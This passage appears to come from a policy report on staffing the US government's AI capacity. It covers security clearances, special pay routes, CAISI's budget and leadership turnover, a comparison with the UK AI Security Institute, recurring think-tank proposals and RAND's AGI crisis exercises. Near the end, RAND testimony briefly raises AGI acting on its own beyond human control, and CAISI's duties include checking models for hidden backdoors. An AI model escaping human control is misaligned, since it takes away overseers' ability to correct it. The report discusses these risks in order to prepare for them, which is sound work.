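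Faster vetting could also let in a spy. An engineer at a frontier company is already an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, and a clearance would make her a more valuable one because she would know about both her company's models and the government's secrets. Skipping interviews or checks on her foreign contacts would be a poor way to save time. Shortening the adjudication queue is much safer, at least where files are waiting for someone to read them. However, DCSA's averages do not separate the time files spend waiting from the time staff spend working on them.

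A reserve is better than improvisation for clearances, because officials could investigate its members at the normal pace before an emergency instead of granting interim clearances during an attack. A few hundred more people would also add very little to the 3.7 million who held clearances in 2023.

Reservists would still need competent people to report to. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists argued in The Washington Sun that outside advisers are a "band aid" and will not be enough by themselves. In the grid scenario, someone inside government has to recognize that the AI system may be the problem and decide which experts to call. If no permanent employee can do that, the government may call the reserve too late or not at all.

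## Special pay and the staffing of the government's AI testing center

For the most advanced AI models, that permanent employee would most likely work at CAISI. The center had only 20 to 30 full-time staff in March 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. In December 2025, NIST (2025) advertised a research scientist job there that paid between $120,579 and $195,200. The think tank put median pay for software engineers at AI companies at more than $500,000. Agencies have several lawful ways to pay more than the General Schedule, but hardly any federal job can come near that figure. More fundamentally, CAISI has had little money to hire anyone at any salary.

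### Lawful ways to pay more

The Office of Personnel Management can set special salary rates for occupations or places where agencies struggle to recruit. In 2023 the Department of Veterans Affairs used them to give about 7,000 IT staff an average raise of 17 percent. Special rates have the same legal cap as the General Schedule, so they can raise the pay of a mid-career network engineer but not of a senior researcher who already earns the maximum.

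Agencies can also add recruitment and retention incentives worth up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with OPM's approval. According to the America First Policy Institute, a second cap limited salary and bonuses together to $250,600 in 2025. An engineer on the top salary of $195,200 who received a 25 percent bonus would have earned $244,000, so OPM's permission to double the bonus would have added only $6,600 that year.

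Critical position pay lets OPM raise the salary for a particular job that requires very high expertise. The Defense Department can appoint "highly qualified experts" outside the normal hiring and pay rules. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, has its own authority to hire scientists and engineers for a few years at a time.

| Route | Highest pay | How many people |
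| --- | --- | --- |
| Special salary rates | $197,200 (2026) | No fixed limit |
| Recruitment and retention incentives | $250,600 including salary (2025) | No fixed limit |
| Critical position pay | $250,600 (2025), or more with the President's approval | Up to 800 posts across the government |
| Senior scientific and professional posts | $225,700 (2025) | OPM allots posts to each agency |
| Highly qualified experts | About the senior scientific rate, plus extra payments | Up to 2,500 in the Defense Department |
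| DARPA's scientific authority | $375,900 for five posts (2025), the senior scientific rate for the rest | Up to 140 |
| Homeland Security's cybersecurity system | $332,100 (2021) | No fixed limit; first-year goal of 150 |

Most of the numbers on the right are legal limits, and agencies have used only a small part of their allowance for critical position pay. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to create an AI version of the Defense Department's expert program that would let each agency head or chief AI officer hire up to 20 people, nearly enough to double CAISI's staff.

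### The Homeland Security experiment

In December 2014, Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security to build its own personnel system for cybersecurity staff, outside the General Schedule. The department opened it almost seven years later, in November 2021, as the Cybersecurity Talent Management System. Officials first had to design new job categories, skills tests and pay ranges, and then write a federal regulation to put them into effect.

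The system was designed to fix much of what technologists dislike about federal hiring. Applicants prove their skills through tests and simulations, and the department sets pay based on those skills and market rates. At launch, most salaries could go up to $255,800, the Vice President's official salary at the time, and a few could reach $332,100.

The department wanted to fill 150 priority jobs in the first year. It fell short, and after two years the system still had, at most, a number of people in the low hundreds. The US Tech Force put about 500 engineers to work within a year of its launch, using ordinary federal pay and an existing hiring authority. The comparison slightly favors the Tech Force, since junior software engineers are easier to find than experienced security specialists. But it suggests that an agency that needs staff quickly should make full use of existing hiring rules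 before asking for new ones.

The 2014 law that allowed higher pay for scarce specialists also put them on probation for three years, which made them easier to dismiss than most of their colleagues. Nearly everyone ever hired under the system had joined after February 2022, and so was still on probation when the mass dismissals began in February 2025.

In September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, had paid retention incentives meant for cyber specialists to 240 employees in other jobs. CISA had spent more than $138 million on the program since fiscal 2020. Bonuses paid this broadly cost a lot and do little to keep the few people an agency most needs.

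CAISI can use the pay system of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead of waiting seven years for its own. NIST uses broad pay bands rather than GS grades, which gives managers more room to offer a strong candidate a high starting salary. In a vacancy notice for the center's Frontier Assessment team, NIST used direct hire authority and offered a term that it could extend to four years. Senior researchers could earn more in scientific and professional posts. A Senate bill, summarized in congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035.

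### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. The President requested $50 million for fiscal 2025, and the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) praised the request. Congress did not provide the $50 million. The institute instead received a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal technology.

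The institute's first director left in February 2025. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The institute was barely a year old, so almost all of its staff were at risk of dismissal. NIST dismissed only about 70 people, in early March, but for several weeks the government's main AI testers had good reason to look for other jobs.

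In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on national security and foreign models. CIO Dive noted at the time that proposed budget cuts and the loss of key staff had already raised doubts about NIST's capacity.

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

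In June the administration also stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials with questions about the reports (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The center's website still has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so the order may have come later or may not have covered foreign models.

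By the end of September the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to two former officials, the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could now shape the center's findings, but others think that being closer to the President could bring it more influence and money.

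The center has a small staff for the range of its duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with AI companies, tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessments of foreign models, and checks for hidden backdoors. The center is also supposed to coordinate testing across agencies and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it 17 tasks, and it has fewer than two employees for each.

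The center does some of its work through partners. In October the company Scale released DualChem, a test of AI risks in chemistry and Scale's first benchmark from its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on September 30, listed each of the center's six teams as "not hiring at this time".

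### The British institute

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer includes the loan, which brings the total to $15 million, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. These comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

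| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual budget | $10–15 million | About $80–90 million |
| Staff | 20–30 in March 2026 | More than three times as many |
| Advertised technical pay in 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 | £65,000–£145,000, or about $86,000–$193,000 |
| Citizenship | US citizens only | British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, and some other Europeans |

The top salaries are almost identical, but the British range starts lower. The British institute pays an ordinary civil service salary plus a technical allowance, which makes up more than half of total pay at the highest level. The allowance is a simple way to exceed a rigid pay scale without a separate personnel system.

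Pay therefore explains little of the difference in size. It may explain some, because engineers compare a government salary with what they could earn nearby. CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, where several leading AI companies are based, and $195,200 is less attractive there than £145,000 is in London. But the budget can explain why one institute is more than three times as large as the other, and local pay plausibly cannot.

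Britain can also recruit from a wider pool. A Canadian or Indian researcher with the right to work in the UK can generally apply to the British institute, but CAISI would have to turn the same person away. This matters because most new American doctorates in the field go to non-citizens.

Politicians also have less control over government appointments in Britain than in the United States. British civil servants must be chosen on merit through open competition, under rules overseen by an independent commission, and ministers have little say over ordinary posts. The British institute is not fully independent, because it is part of a government department, but a researcher considering its top job would have less reason to fear being removed within a week because of her previous employer.

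The British institute appears to get more out of its access to new models than CAISI does. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on recent models listed several weaknesses that the British institute had discovered and none that CAISI had. That may understate CAISI's contribution, since it could have shared findings privately with the companies or other agencies. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. More staff would not increase that influence unless senior officials started asking for their advice.

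### What $84 million would pay for

In May 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs, by Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis. They spoke to AI testing organizations, compared staffing at similar institutes, and estimated how many people each of the center's tasks would take. They concluded that the center needs at least $84 million a year (IFP 2026). A later IFP report on automated AI research puts the corresponding staff at 184 people.

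Dividing one number by the other gives about $456,000 per person, which looks extravagant for an office where almost nobody can earn $200,000. The assumptions that IFP published show where the rest goes:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salaries | 184 people at $195,200 | $35.9 million |
| Benefits and internal running costs | 80 percent of salaries | $28.7 million |
| Other overhead | 10 percent of the two items above | $6.5 million |
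| Contracts and grants | 10 percent of the three items above | $7.1 million |
| Computing | 8 percent of the same three items | $5.7 million |
| Total | | $83.9 million |

Salaries make up only 43 percent of the total. The model uses one salary for all staff, which the paper acknowledges is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior researchers. The model bases benefits and running costs on NIST's own operating spending per dollar of salary.

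The computing estimate, about $31,000 a year per employee, is the one most likely to be too low. To find the most a model can do, testers have to try many setups, often letting the model work for hours on each attempt, and repeat the process when the next model comes out. Companies may provide some of this computing for free. If they did not, and computing cost three times as much as IFP assumed, the total would rise to about $95 million.

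The center's current spending also suggests that $456,000 per person is not generous. In fiscal 2026, CAISI had $15 million and 20 to 30 staff, or $500,000 to $750,000 per employee. That figure should fall as the center grows and spreads its fixed costs over more people. If it stayed at $600,000, a staff of 184 would cost $110 million.

The America First Policy Institute recommends $50 million to $100 million a year but does not say how many people that should support. IFP's cost per person can be used to compare its range with what the center has received and with other proposals:

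| Budget | Amount | Staff at IFP's cost per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual allocation reported in November 2026 | $10 million | 22 |
| Fiscal 2026, including the loan | $15 million | 33 |
| House bill to put the center into law | $20 million | 44 |
| President Trump's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| America First Policy Institute, low end | $50 million | 110 |
| IFP | $84 million | 184 |
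| America First Policy Institute, high end | $100 million | 219 |

CAISI is thus about as big as its budget allows. The loan was due to run out at the end of fiscal 2026, the same day the careers page was last updated. NIST has not explained the pause in hiring, but losing a third of the center's money could be the reason.

The proposals have support in both parties, at least in principle. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The House Science Committee approved the bill to put the center into law on June 25, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Its supporters had wanted to authorize closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the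 money, because an authorization doesn't provide any.

IFP points out that the administration could act without Congress. Commerce could move money from NIST's research account of about $1.1 billion, much of which its leaders can redirect, or use a departmental fund for one-time expenses. Taking $69 million from the research account, about 6 percent of the total, would raise CAISI's funding to $84 million. NIST's other laboratories would lose that money and would presumably object.

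Some arguments for a larger sum are weaker. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it matched the British institute's share of total government spending. But testing a model costs about the same in either country, and that cost doesn't depend on how much the government spends on unrelated things such as federal pensions. The $84 million estimate is more persuasive because it is based on a list of tasks.

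Growing from about 25 people to 184 would also take time, even if the money arrived quickly. Each new evaluator needs someone experienced to check her work, and the center has few people who can do that. IFP's smaller option, at $26 million, would pay for about 57 staff and basic tests of the most serious risks. It is close to the President's request, and CAISI could probably absorb that many people within a year or two. Going straight to $84 million would risk hiring people before the center had work for them, as the other agency did with its AI staff. IFP argued in its later report that the center's autonomy and access to senior officials matter more than its size.

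### How much pay matters now

The NSCAI was talking about technologists in general when it said in 2021 that compensation was not the biggest obstacle to recruiting. Pay is a much bigger obstacle to recruiting frontier AI researchers. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that Meta offered individuals as much as $1.5 billion, an extreme offer that almost no other employer could match. The median of more than $500,000 is a better guide to typical pay, although it comes from a website where employees report their own pay, and much of that pay is stock whose value can fall.

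An engineer who left a job with median pay at an AI company for one at the top of CAISI's pay range would take a pay cut of about 60 percent. With the largest bonus the law allows, the cut would still be about half. She would probably also have to sell her shares in AI companies and give up any that had not vested.

Yet CAISI has attracted excellent people on these terms. Transformer reports that it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. In mid-2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and several of its staff came from frontier AI companies. The British institute has built a much larger team on similar salaries. This supports the commission's view. Some researchers will accept far less money for work they consider important, especially if they have already earned a lot in industry.

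Everyone on CAISI's staff was willing to take the pay cut, so this evidence has the same selection problem as Schmidt's conversations with people who had left government. It shows only that about 25 people would accept the lower pay. IFP's budget implies a technical and policy staff of around 148, and the next hundred hires may care more about money than the first 25 did. They may also have young children or student loans, and no shares to sell.

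Matching the industry median for all 148 would add about $45 million a year in salaries. Congress could afford that, but CAISI has no authority to pay that much, and paying testers more than twice what Cabinet secretaries earn would be hard to defend politically. A more realistic plan would be to use the existing higher rates for perhaps a dozen senior researchers who can train everyone else. Raising 12 salaries from $195,200 to $250,600 would cost about $665,000 a year, less than 5 percent of the center's fiscal 2026 budget.

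Special pay would do little for a candidate who expects the job to disappear. A new CAISI employee may have to serve a one-year trial period and get NIST's written approval to stay on afterwards. Two directors have also left the center within four months, and its staff may no longer be able to publish their findings, although many researchers value publishing highly. These problems would cost less to fix than the pay gap, and fixing them first would show more clearly how many people the salary itself is keeping away.

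## Why the same recommendations keep returning

Since November 2025, three think tanks have asked the government to give CAISI more money: the Center for a New American Security, the America First Policy Institute and the Institute for Progress (IFP). Their central complaint, that too few people in government understand AI, has barely changed since the NSCAI made it in 2021, although the proposed remedies have changed more.

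The table compares eight reports and plans. Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* for the Center for a New American Security. The table also includes an exception to the pattern, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the President from the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after the NSCAI closed. A dash means a measure is not among the document's main staffing proposals.

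| Date | Document | Academy | Reserve | Special pay | Clearance reform | Industry exchange | Hiring drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | NSCAI final report | Yes | Yes | – | In part | – | Yes |
| October 2023 | President Biden's order on AI | – | – | In part | In part | – | Yes |
| January 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| November 2025 | Egan and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | – |
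| November 2025 | Institute for Law & AI and partners | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| December 2025 | OPM's plan for the US Tech Force | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| March 2026 | America First Policy Institute | – | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| August 2026 | IFP | – | – | – | – | In part | In part |

Only the NSCAI asked for an academy. Egan and colleagues wanted Congress to fund CAISI properly and the government to make it the lead agency on AI risks, but they recommended none of the six measures. IFP wanted CAISI to grow to 184 people and to place some of them inside AI companies. The AGI report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, the NSCAI's successor, called for several large AGI programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. Its main staffing proposal was a small team of strategists reporting to the Vice President's office, and it had no plan to hire more engineers.

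Two government documents took a broader view. The House's bipartisan AI task force, with 24 members from 20 committees, published its report in December 2024, and the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Egan and colleagues called the plan an ambitious foundation but wrote that many of its initiatives still needed legal authority, detailed rules and money.

### A complaint older than the AI boom

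Every two years GAO updates its High-Risk List of government operations that are vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need major reform. GAO added the management of federal staff in 2001, twenty years before the NSCAI's final report. Skills gaps became the focus of that entry in February 2011, according to GAO's *Strategic Management of Human Capital*.

The problem extends well beyond technology. In 2021, skills gaps played a significant role in 22 of the 35 other areas on GAO's high-risk list, Federal Times (2021) reported. In GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025), 20 of 38 areas were on the list partly because of skills gaps or too few staff. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, was short of people to inspect drug factories. The two counts are worded differently, so the small drop is weak evidence of progress.

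GAO rates each area on five criteria. In 2025, it found that OPM had fully met one criterion for federal staffing, leadership commitment, partly because OPM had issued guidance on classifying AI jobs. OPM had partially met the criteria for capacity, planning and monitoring, and had not met the one for demonstrated progress. All five ratings were unchanged from 2023 and cover the period before the 2025 cuts. OPM also had skills gaps of its own, including in data analytics, and no plan for closing them.

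In May 2024 GAO gave OPM 16 priority recommendations. GAO (2025) reported that by August 2025 OPM had carried out three, which concerned cybersecurity, the payroll database and privacy. The ones on skills gaps and hiring authorities were still open.

### Whether the need is real

If agencies really lack technical staff, important work should be going undone, and services should improve when engineers arrive. There is some evidence of both. According to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, GAO reported in March 2026 that an IRS research group had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time during 2025. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025 and planned more, but had not identified the skills it needed to run them.

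The best evidence of benefits comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. After the pandemic, states had to start checking again whether people still qualified, and the US Digital Service and the federal agency that oversees Medicaid helped four states do this. A November 2025 study in *Health Affairs* estimated that, compared with other states, this help raised the share of automated renewals by 21.6 percentage points and cut procedural denials by 8.3 points. The sample is small and the work had little to do with advanced AI, but a comparison with other states is much better evidence than a panel of officials' statements that they need more staff.

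So the need is probably real, but that doesn't explain why it has lasted so long. Agencies left 1,829 vetted candidates waiting in June 2026, presumably because they couldn't fund the posts or had more urgent uses for the money.

### Authority without money or recruiters

The same recommendations may keep returning because Congress often creates a program or a hiring power without funding it, and advocates come back later to ask for the money. The clearest examples are in cybersecurity.

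The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a national cyberspace strategy, published 82 recommendations in March 2020. Congress put many of them into the defense act for fiscal 2021, including a program at NIST to develop the cybersecurity workforce. The President's next budget requested no money for that program and dropped a cybersecurity training program at CISA, according to FCW's *New Solarium report highlights policy strides, funding stumbling blocks* (2021). "Authorizing an activity doesn't do much good without funding behind it," said Laura Bate, the commission's senior director.

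Congress did something similar in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026, to prepare the department for advanced AI and artificial general intelligence. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only every three months. At the end of June, they could find no public sign that it existed. The committee's report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.

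Recruiters are also scarce, even though applicants are plentiful. Jennifer Anastasoff, who now runs the Tech Talent Project, told a conference in November 2026 that about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in public service through her organization. She asked the administrators in the room whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. NobleReach, a nonprofit that places young technologists in government, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first class and 3,000 applicants two classes later.

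A lack of money and recruiters best explains why so many proposals stall after Congress accepts them. The Tech Force is an exception, because agencies hired about 500 engineers from their own budgets in less than a year even though OPM had no dedicated appropriation for the program. Agencies can find some money for technical staff when an administration pushes hard enough. The America First Policy Institute suggests that Congress could make this easier by giving the Tech Force $50 million, so that OPM could pay a third of each member's salary.

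### The AI Talent Act

On December 10, 2025, six members of Congress introduced the *AI Talent Act* (2025), which is mainly about how agencies assess candidates. Human resources staff often cannot tell a good machine-learning engineer from a bad one. Under the bill, an agency's own experts could write a test for a particular job, such as a coding exercise or a structured interview, and use it to rank the applicants. Other agencies could reuse the test or hire from the same list of candidates.

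Five years after the bill became law, agencies could no longer rely mainly on automated self-assessments. An agency's head of personnel could waive this rule, but only with written reasons that OPM would have to publish.

Most of the bill's provisions are optional. Agencies "may" set up talent teams of recruiters and assessment experts, and OPM "may" set up a central team to support them. OPM would have to run an online platform for sharing tests, which users would rate, but it would not have to check whether the tests work. The bill authorizes no money for any of this.

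Much of the bill also repeats existing policy, since OPM already requires a technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire. The bill would give this requirement a firmer legal basis and add the shared platform, but agencies would still have to find experts with time to write and grade the tests. It applies only to the competitive service, so it would not change hiring for the Tech Force.

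The bill has made no visible progress. The wtfvote.us tracking page, *AI Talent Act*, listed no action after the bill was referred to the House Oversight Committee on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Gains that later governments reverse

A recommendation can also return because someone adopted it and someone else undid the work. If that is happening, advocates would be asking the government to restore what was undone, and some recommendations would move from "done" back to "not done". Nobody has tracked the NSCAI's recommendations carefully enough to check this, but the Solarium Commission's successor project scores all 82 of the commission's original recommendations every year.

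Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, gives the results as percentages. The table converts them into numbers of recommendations:

| Score | What it means | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implemented | A law, executive order or other definitive action has adopted it | 18 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Nearing implementation | It has a clear path to approval, or law or policy covers part of it | 11 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
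| On track | Congress or officials are considering it, or there are signs of progress | 36 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Progress limited | Nobody has rejected it, but nobody is known to be acting on it | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Significant barriers | It is unlikely to move soon, but is ready if a crisis prompts action | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The share of recommendations in the top category rose every year until 2024, when it reached 48 percent, then fell to about 35 percent in 2025. The category had a net loss of ten recommendations that year, which put the total below its 2023 level.

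Some of these reversals are easy to see. In August 2025, the Director of National Intelligence announced the closure of a center that the Biden administration had reestablished to combine intelligence on cyber threats. The State Department's cyber bureau still exists and is still authorized by law, but Ma downgraded its rating to partial implementation because of cuts to its staff and funding.

The bureau's downgrade also departs from the written definition of the scores, under which a recommendation counts as implemented once Congress has passed it into law. If Ma had applied that definition strictly, the bureau would have kept its top score. Considering staff and money is more sensible, but it means the 2025 fall depends partly on judgment. The earlier scores may also have been too generous, since a program could reach the top category without hiring anyone.

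The project that scores the recommendations also campaigns for them, so its scorers are not neutral either. Ma writes that more than three-quarters of a larger set of 116 recommendations are implemented or close to it, but the numbers in the report's chart come to 68 percent. The scoring also has no category for a recommendation that the commission has decided was a bad idea. A proposal that fails stays on the list until someone adopts it, which is one reason old recommendations keep coming back.

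Even with these flaws, the tracking is the best measured parallel for AI staffing. Only a few of the 82 recommendations directly concern the workforce, but many of the others need staff to carry them out. Three of Ma's five top priorities for 2025 involve restoring something, including the staff and funding that CISA lost. AI hiring followed a similar pattern in 2025, when the government cut its technical staff and then launched the Tech Force.

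Reversals can't fully explain the pattern, though. The NSCAI, GAO and the Solarium Commission were all asking for more skilled staff years before the 2025 cuts made that recommendation more pressing.

### Cheap to propose

A member of Congress can sponsor a bill on AI hiring without raising a tax or regulating a company. If this helps explain why the same recommendations keep returning, these bills should attract many supporters but little funding, and the expensive versions should gradually disappear.

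The AI Talent Act fits this explanation well because groups with different priorities support it. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025) listed endorsements from Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which generally favors faster adoption of AI, and the Bipartisan Policy Center. The academy proposed by the NSCAI also fits. It was the most expensive of the commission's staffing ideas, Congress replaced it with a scholarship, and none of the later documents in the table proposes it again. But think tanks do sometimes ask for substantial funding. IFP wants $84 million a year for CAISI, and the America First Policy Institute suggests $100 million for a Pentagon pilot of a part-time Tech Force Reserve.

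Proposals meet opposition when they become specific. Nobody campaigns against hiring good engineers, but ethics lawyers object to letting managers keep their company stock, and NIST's other laboratories would presumably resist paying for CAISI's growth. A general call for talent avoids these disputes because it omits the details that cause them.

Some authors also deliberately choose proposals with little downside. IFP looked for low-regret measures in case its concerns about automated AI research turned out to be wrong. This is a reasonable way to choose policies under uncertainty, and it means authors who use the same test will often recommend staffing measures, whatever they think about the future of AI.

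### Borrowing from earlier reports

Policy authors read each other's work, so some of the repetition may be copying. If so, later documents would likely cite earlier ones and reuse their figures and phrases, often without new evidence.

Several proposals reuse earlier work. IFP supports its funding request for CAISI with its own earlier estimate and the America First Policy Institute's range of $50 million to $100 million. In April 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a large AI bill that combined more than 20 earlier proposals, according to Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026). Lieu's office said these proposals acted on many of the House task force's recommendations. The AI Talent Act refers to "artificial intelligence enabling roles", the broad category that the Biden administration used to count its recruits.

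Reports sometimes leave out recommendations from the work they cite. The Special Competitive Studies Project's AGI memo cited the NSCAI's final report but left out the commission's staffing plan. Some reports that repeat a recommendation also add evidence about what to do. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners interviewed officials and compared hiring routes, and IFP estimated how many people each of CAISI's tasks would take. A report that only cites these two adds no new evidence, so the number of reports making a recommendation is a poor guide to how well supported it is.

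### Agreement between the parties

Three Democrats and three Republicans sponsored the AI Talent Act. They shared a goal but supported it for different reasons. Jacobs, a California Democrat, wanted agencies to have the expertise to "innovate safely". Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, wanted the government to understand AI in order "to win the AI race". People with different politics have less reason to share the same mistakes, but neither of these two offered evidence that talent teams produce better hires.

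Outside Congress, people who want the government to recruit more technical talent sometimes hold opposite views of what the obstacles are. The America First Policy Institute argues that strong job protections make agencies reluctant to hire and that diversity programs put technologists off. Ma argues that weaker job protections discourage good candidates and that ending diversity programs has cut off part of the supply. A policy based on one account could make the problem worse if the other is right.

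Bipartisan support has not reliably led to success either. The civilian reserve bill of 2021 had sponsors from both parties and still failed. Members of both parties have also tried repeatedly to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until lawmakers closed it in 1995. The Solarium Commission recommended bringing it back in 2020, at a cost of about $6 million. Congress has not done so, and supporters introduced another bill in the fall of 2026 (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*).

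A trial would provide better evidence about the AI Talent Act than another endorsement. OPM could have some agencies start using expert-written tests a year before others, then compare how managers rate the new hires and how many are still there two years later. OPM would have to choose the agencies at random, because those that volunteered first would probably be the ones that already hired well.

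## Whether government technical staff help in every AGI future

Advocates often defend hiring technical staff into government as a low-regret measure, because an agency that understands AI should make better decisions however AI develops. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, who will build it or what it will be able to do, so a policy that depends on one forecast could easily fail. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) wrote that national security leaders, whether bullish or bearish about AI, should be ready to adapt their plans.

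### The case for hiring under uncertainty

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, make the fullest version of this argument in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI might cause a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody can confidently predict its abilities or risks, and that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. They also assume that building institutions that can provide this oversight takes years, so a government that waits for proof will start too late.

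Winter and Bullock call recruiting and keeping excellent staff the most important factor in building this ability. They want governments to hire more experts than today's rules require, as a reserve in case a dangerous model appears. They accept that the money may be wasted, but argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost many times over.

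This is a good argument that hiring is worth its cost, but it doesn't show that hiring is the best use of the money. The same reasoning would justify vaccine factories, backup power systems and almost anything else with a small chance of helping. Winter and Bullock also don't claim that staff help in every future. They write that their policies would mostly be redundant if AI progress stalls.

Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization, told a Senate subcommittee that officials might face five problems if AI progress continues (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). AGI could give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back. It could shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it, or teach non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction. It could also act on its own, beyond human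 control. The race to build it could make rival countries nervous enough to start a war.

In a video released with the testimony, Mitre said that national security staff need to understand the technology, experiment with it on networks with enough computing power, and plan for events such as a loss of control. Technical staff would help more with some of the problems he identified than with others. For example, an engineer can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but diplomats would mostly be the ones to calm a nervous rival.

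In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want preparations that work however AGI develops. Their priorities are to make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter enemies' AI-enabled forces. These priorities support hiring engineers only where that work needs them.

IFP has the most practical test. It set five criteria for policies on automated AI research, and concluded that a larger CAISI was worth funding immediately because it would help with many AI risks even if full automation never came. Hiring passes some of the criteria more easily than others:

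| IFP's criterion | Does hiring government AI staff meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Yes, because hiring restricts nobody's research |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Yes, and staff who help agencies use AI speed it up |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely | Only if the agency has useful work for them in the meantime |
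| Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Mostly, though voluntary testing burdens the companies that agree to it and spares those that refuse |
| Avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse | It depends on what powers the staff have and who can dismiss them |

### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

RAND has run "Day After AGI" exercises, in which officials and analysts respond to imaginary AI crises, to find out what they would need in a real one. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. In a typical two-hour session, ten to sixteen people play the President's senior national security advisers. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they recommend a response. Then the crisis changes, and they respond again.

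In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a game in which American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. The paper found that the players' advice depended on technical judgments about whether the claims were true, how much time the government had, and whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. The players wanted the government to be able to assess that lead quickly.

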